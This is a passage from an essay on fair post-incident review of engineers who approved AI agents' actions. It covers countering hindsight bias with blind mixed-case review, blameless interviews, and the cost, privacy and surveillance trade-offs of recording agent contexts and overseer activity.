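### When reviewers already know the outcome

Telling reviewers to be careful does little to reduce hindsight bias, as Fischhoff's experiments and the flood study found. *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014) compares the bias to an optical illusion, which people still see after learning it is an illusion.

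Asking for arguments on the other side works better. Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988) gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some were told which diagnosis was supposedly correct and then estimated the probability they would have given it beforehand. Fewer of them showed hindsight bias if they first had to write one reason supporting each diagnosis.

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked people to list two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently. Listing ten increased hindsight bias, apparently because people found it hard and concluded that the event must have been inevitable. For the 14:05 approval, a form could therefore ask for only one good reason to approve and one good reason to refuse.

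Some outcomes are too well known to hide from reviewers. Anyone who follows AI news would already know about Hugging Face when reviewing OpenAI's June decision. A company could look for reviewers who have missed the news, or disguise the case. Gordon describes an exercise in which Israeli intelligence cadets estimate the chance of an attack from a set of reports. The reports are very similar to those available before the surprise attack of October 1973, altered just enough to hide their origin. The cadets reportedly fail to predict the war year after year, even though the 1973 failure is a standard part of their training.

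The story comes from Gordon's colleagues in the intelligence corps, not from a published study. If it is accurate, it is good evidence that the war was hard to foresee from those reports. It does not fully clear the analysts of 1973, since they might have asked for better reports.

A company can also avoid the effect of publicity by using an AI reviewer whose training data ends before the incident and which has no access to the web. But an older model may be a weaker judge, and the company would still have to check it for the biases that appear when a model reads a record that reveals the outcome. If no reviewer unaware of the outcome is available, the panel should disclose in the report that it knew the outcome, and readers should give a close verdict less weight.

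### Comparison with runs that ended well

Because a review is taking place, reviewers in the first pass will guess that something went wrong. The panel can weaken this clue by mixing the disputed approval with ordinary ones. Each reviewer might receive the records of 20 approvals from the same month, 19 of which ended harmlessly, and decide on each without knowing which one led to the review.

Forensic science has some evidence for this approach too. Miller (1987) had students trained in hair comparison decide whether hairs from a crime matched a suspect's. About 30% of their conclusions were wrong when they received only the suspect's hair for comparison, versus about 4% when they had to pick from a line-up of several people's hair.

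Mixing the disputed request with harmless ones also gives the panel a standard of care. If three in ten reviewers would have refused the disputed request, and about as many would have refused a typical harmless one, the disputed request looked no more suspicious than a harmless one. If nine in ten would have refused it, the engineer has more to explain.

A small panel can miss substantial disagreement, though. If a share q of competent engineers would have refused the request, the chance that none of ten independent reviewers refuses is (1 − q)¹⁰. That chance stays above 5% until q reaches about 26%, so a panel of ten could contain no refusals even if one competent engineer in four would have refused.

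The ordinary runs should include near misses, which the EU code defines as situations where a serious incident could have occurred but did not.

### Interviewing the overseer

The six items cannot show what the engineer noticed, so someone has to ask. Many software companies follow an approach that John Allspaw described in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), while he was at the online marketplace Etsy. Engineers explain what they did, observed, expected and assumed, without fear of punishment. Etsy's later guide for facilitators recommends "how" and "what" questions over "why" questions. For example, a reviewer would ask "What did you see when the request came in?" because "Why did you approve it?" invites the engineer to defend the decision instead of describing what they saw.

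The interview should take place early and before the engineer sees the merged timeline. Gordon recounts a 1975 study by Fischhoff and Beyth in which people remembered giving higher probabilities to political events that later happened than they actually had. An engineer who has read a log with four warnings at the top may sincerely but wrongly remember being uneasy at 14:05.

Overseers can also misremember in their own favour. In the research Gordon reviews, people show less hindsight bias about bad outcomes that reflect on themselves, probably because denying that anyone could have foreseen the harm protects them from blame. The interviewer should therefore compare the overseer's account with the saved screen and the record of openings.

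The case for blameless interviews rests mostly on practitioners' experience, and controlled trials seem to be lacking. The reasoning is plausible because people who expect punishment have a motive to say less. But a company can't honestly promise that an interview will have no consequences if a court can later order it to hand over the notes. It should tell the engineer beforehand who may read the notes.

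### Cost, privacy and surveillance

Saving agents' contexts costs little. A context of 200,000 tokens takes up about 0.8 megabytes. If a company runs 1,000 agents a day and saves a context at each agent's 20 consequential steps, six months of contexts come to about 3 terabytes, which costs less than $100 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Reviewers' time is the larger expense. Five engineers who each spend two hours on the first pass use ten working hours before anyone has looked for a cause. Companies can reasonably reserve the full procedure for cases in which somebody may be blamed and use ordinary postmortems for the rest.

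Privacy is a more serious objection. Saved screens and contexts can contain customers' personal details, passwords and trade secrets, so the archive would attract thieves. A log that nobody can change also seems to conflict with privacy law, because a customer's data can't be deleted from it. One solution is to store the sensitive text separately and put only its fingerprint, computed with a random value mixed in, into the chain. The company can then delete the text, and the chain will still show that an item existed at that point, but no longer what it contained.

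Engineers who oversee agents may reasonably object to a system that records every item they open. If managers use the record to rate performance, engineers will learn to click on everything to protect themselves, and the record will no longer show what they read. Some might avoid opening a worrying trace because having opened it would count against them later. Companies could borrow from the rules on cockpit voice recorders by unsealing the record only for an incident review and barring its use in routine appraisals. They don't need to track eye movements or keystrokes, which would be much more intrusive and still wouldn't prove that an engineer had understood a warning.

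Hiding the outcome can also hide information that reviewers legitimately need. An expert who knows that the volume was lost may ask a better question about how the company labels shared storage, though in a two-pass review they can still ask it in the second pass. The greater danger is that the first record contains too little for anyone to judge the approval. A reviewer who doesn't know what a normal clean-up request looked like, or how often the cost alert fired, may get the answer wrong even without hindsight.
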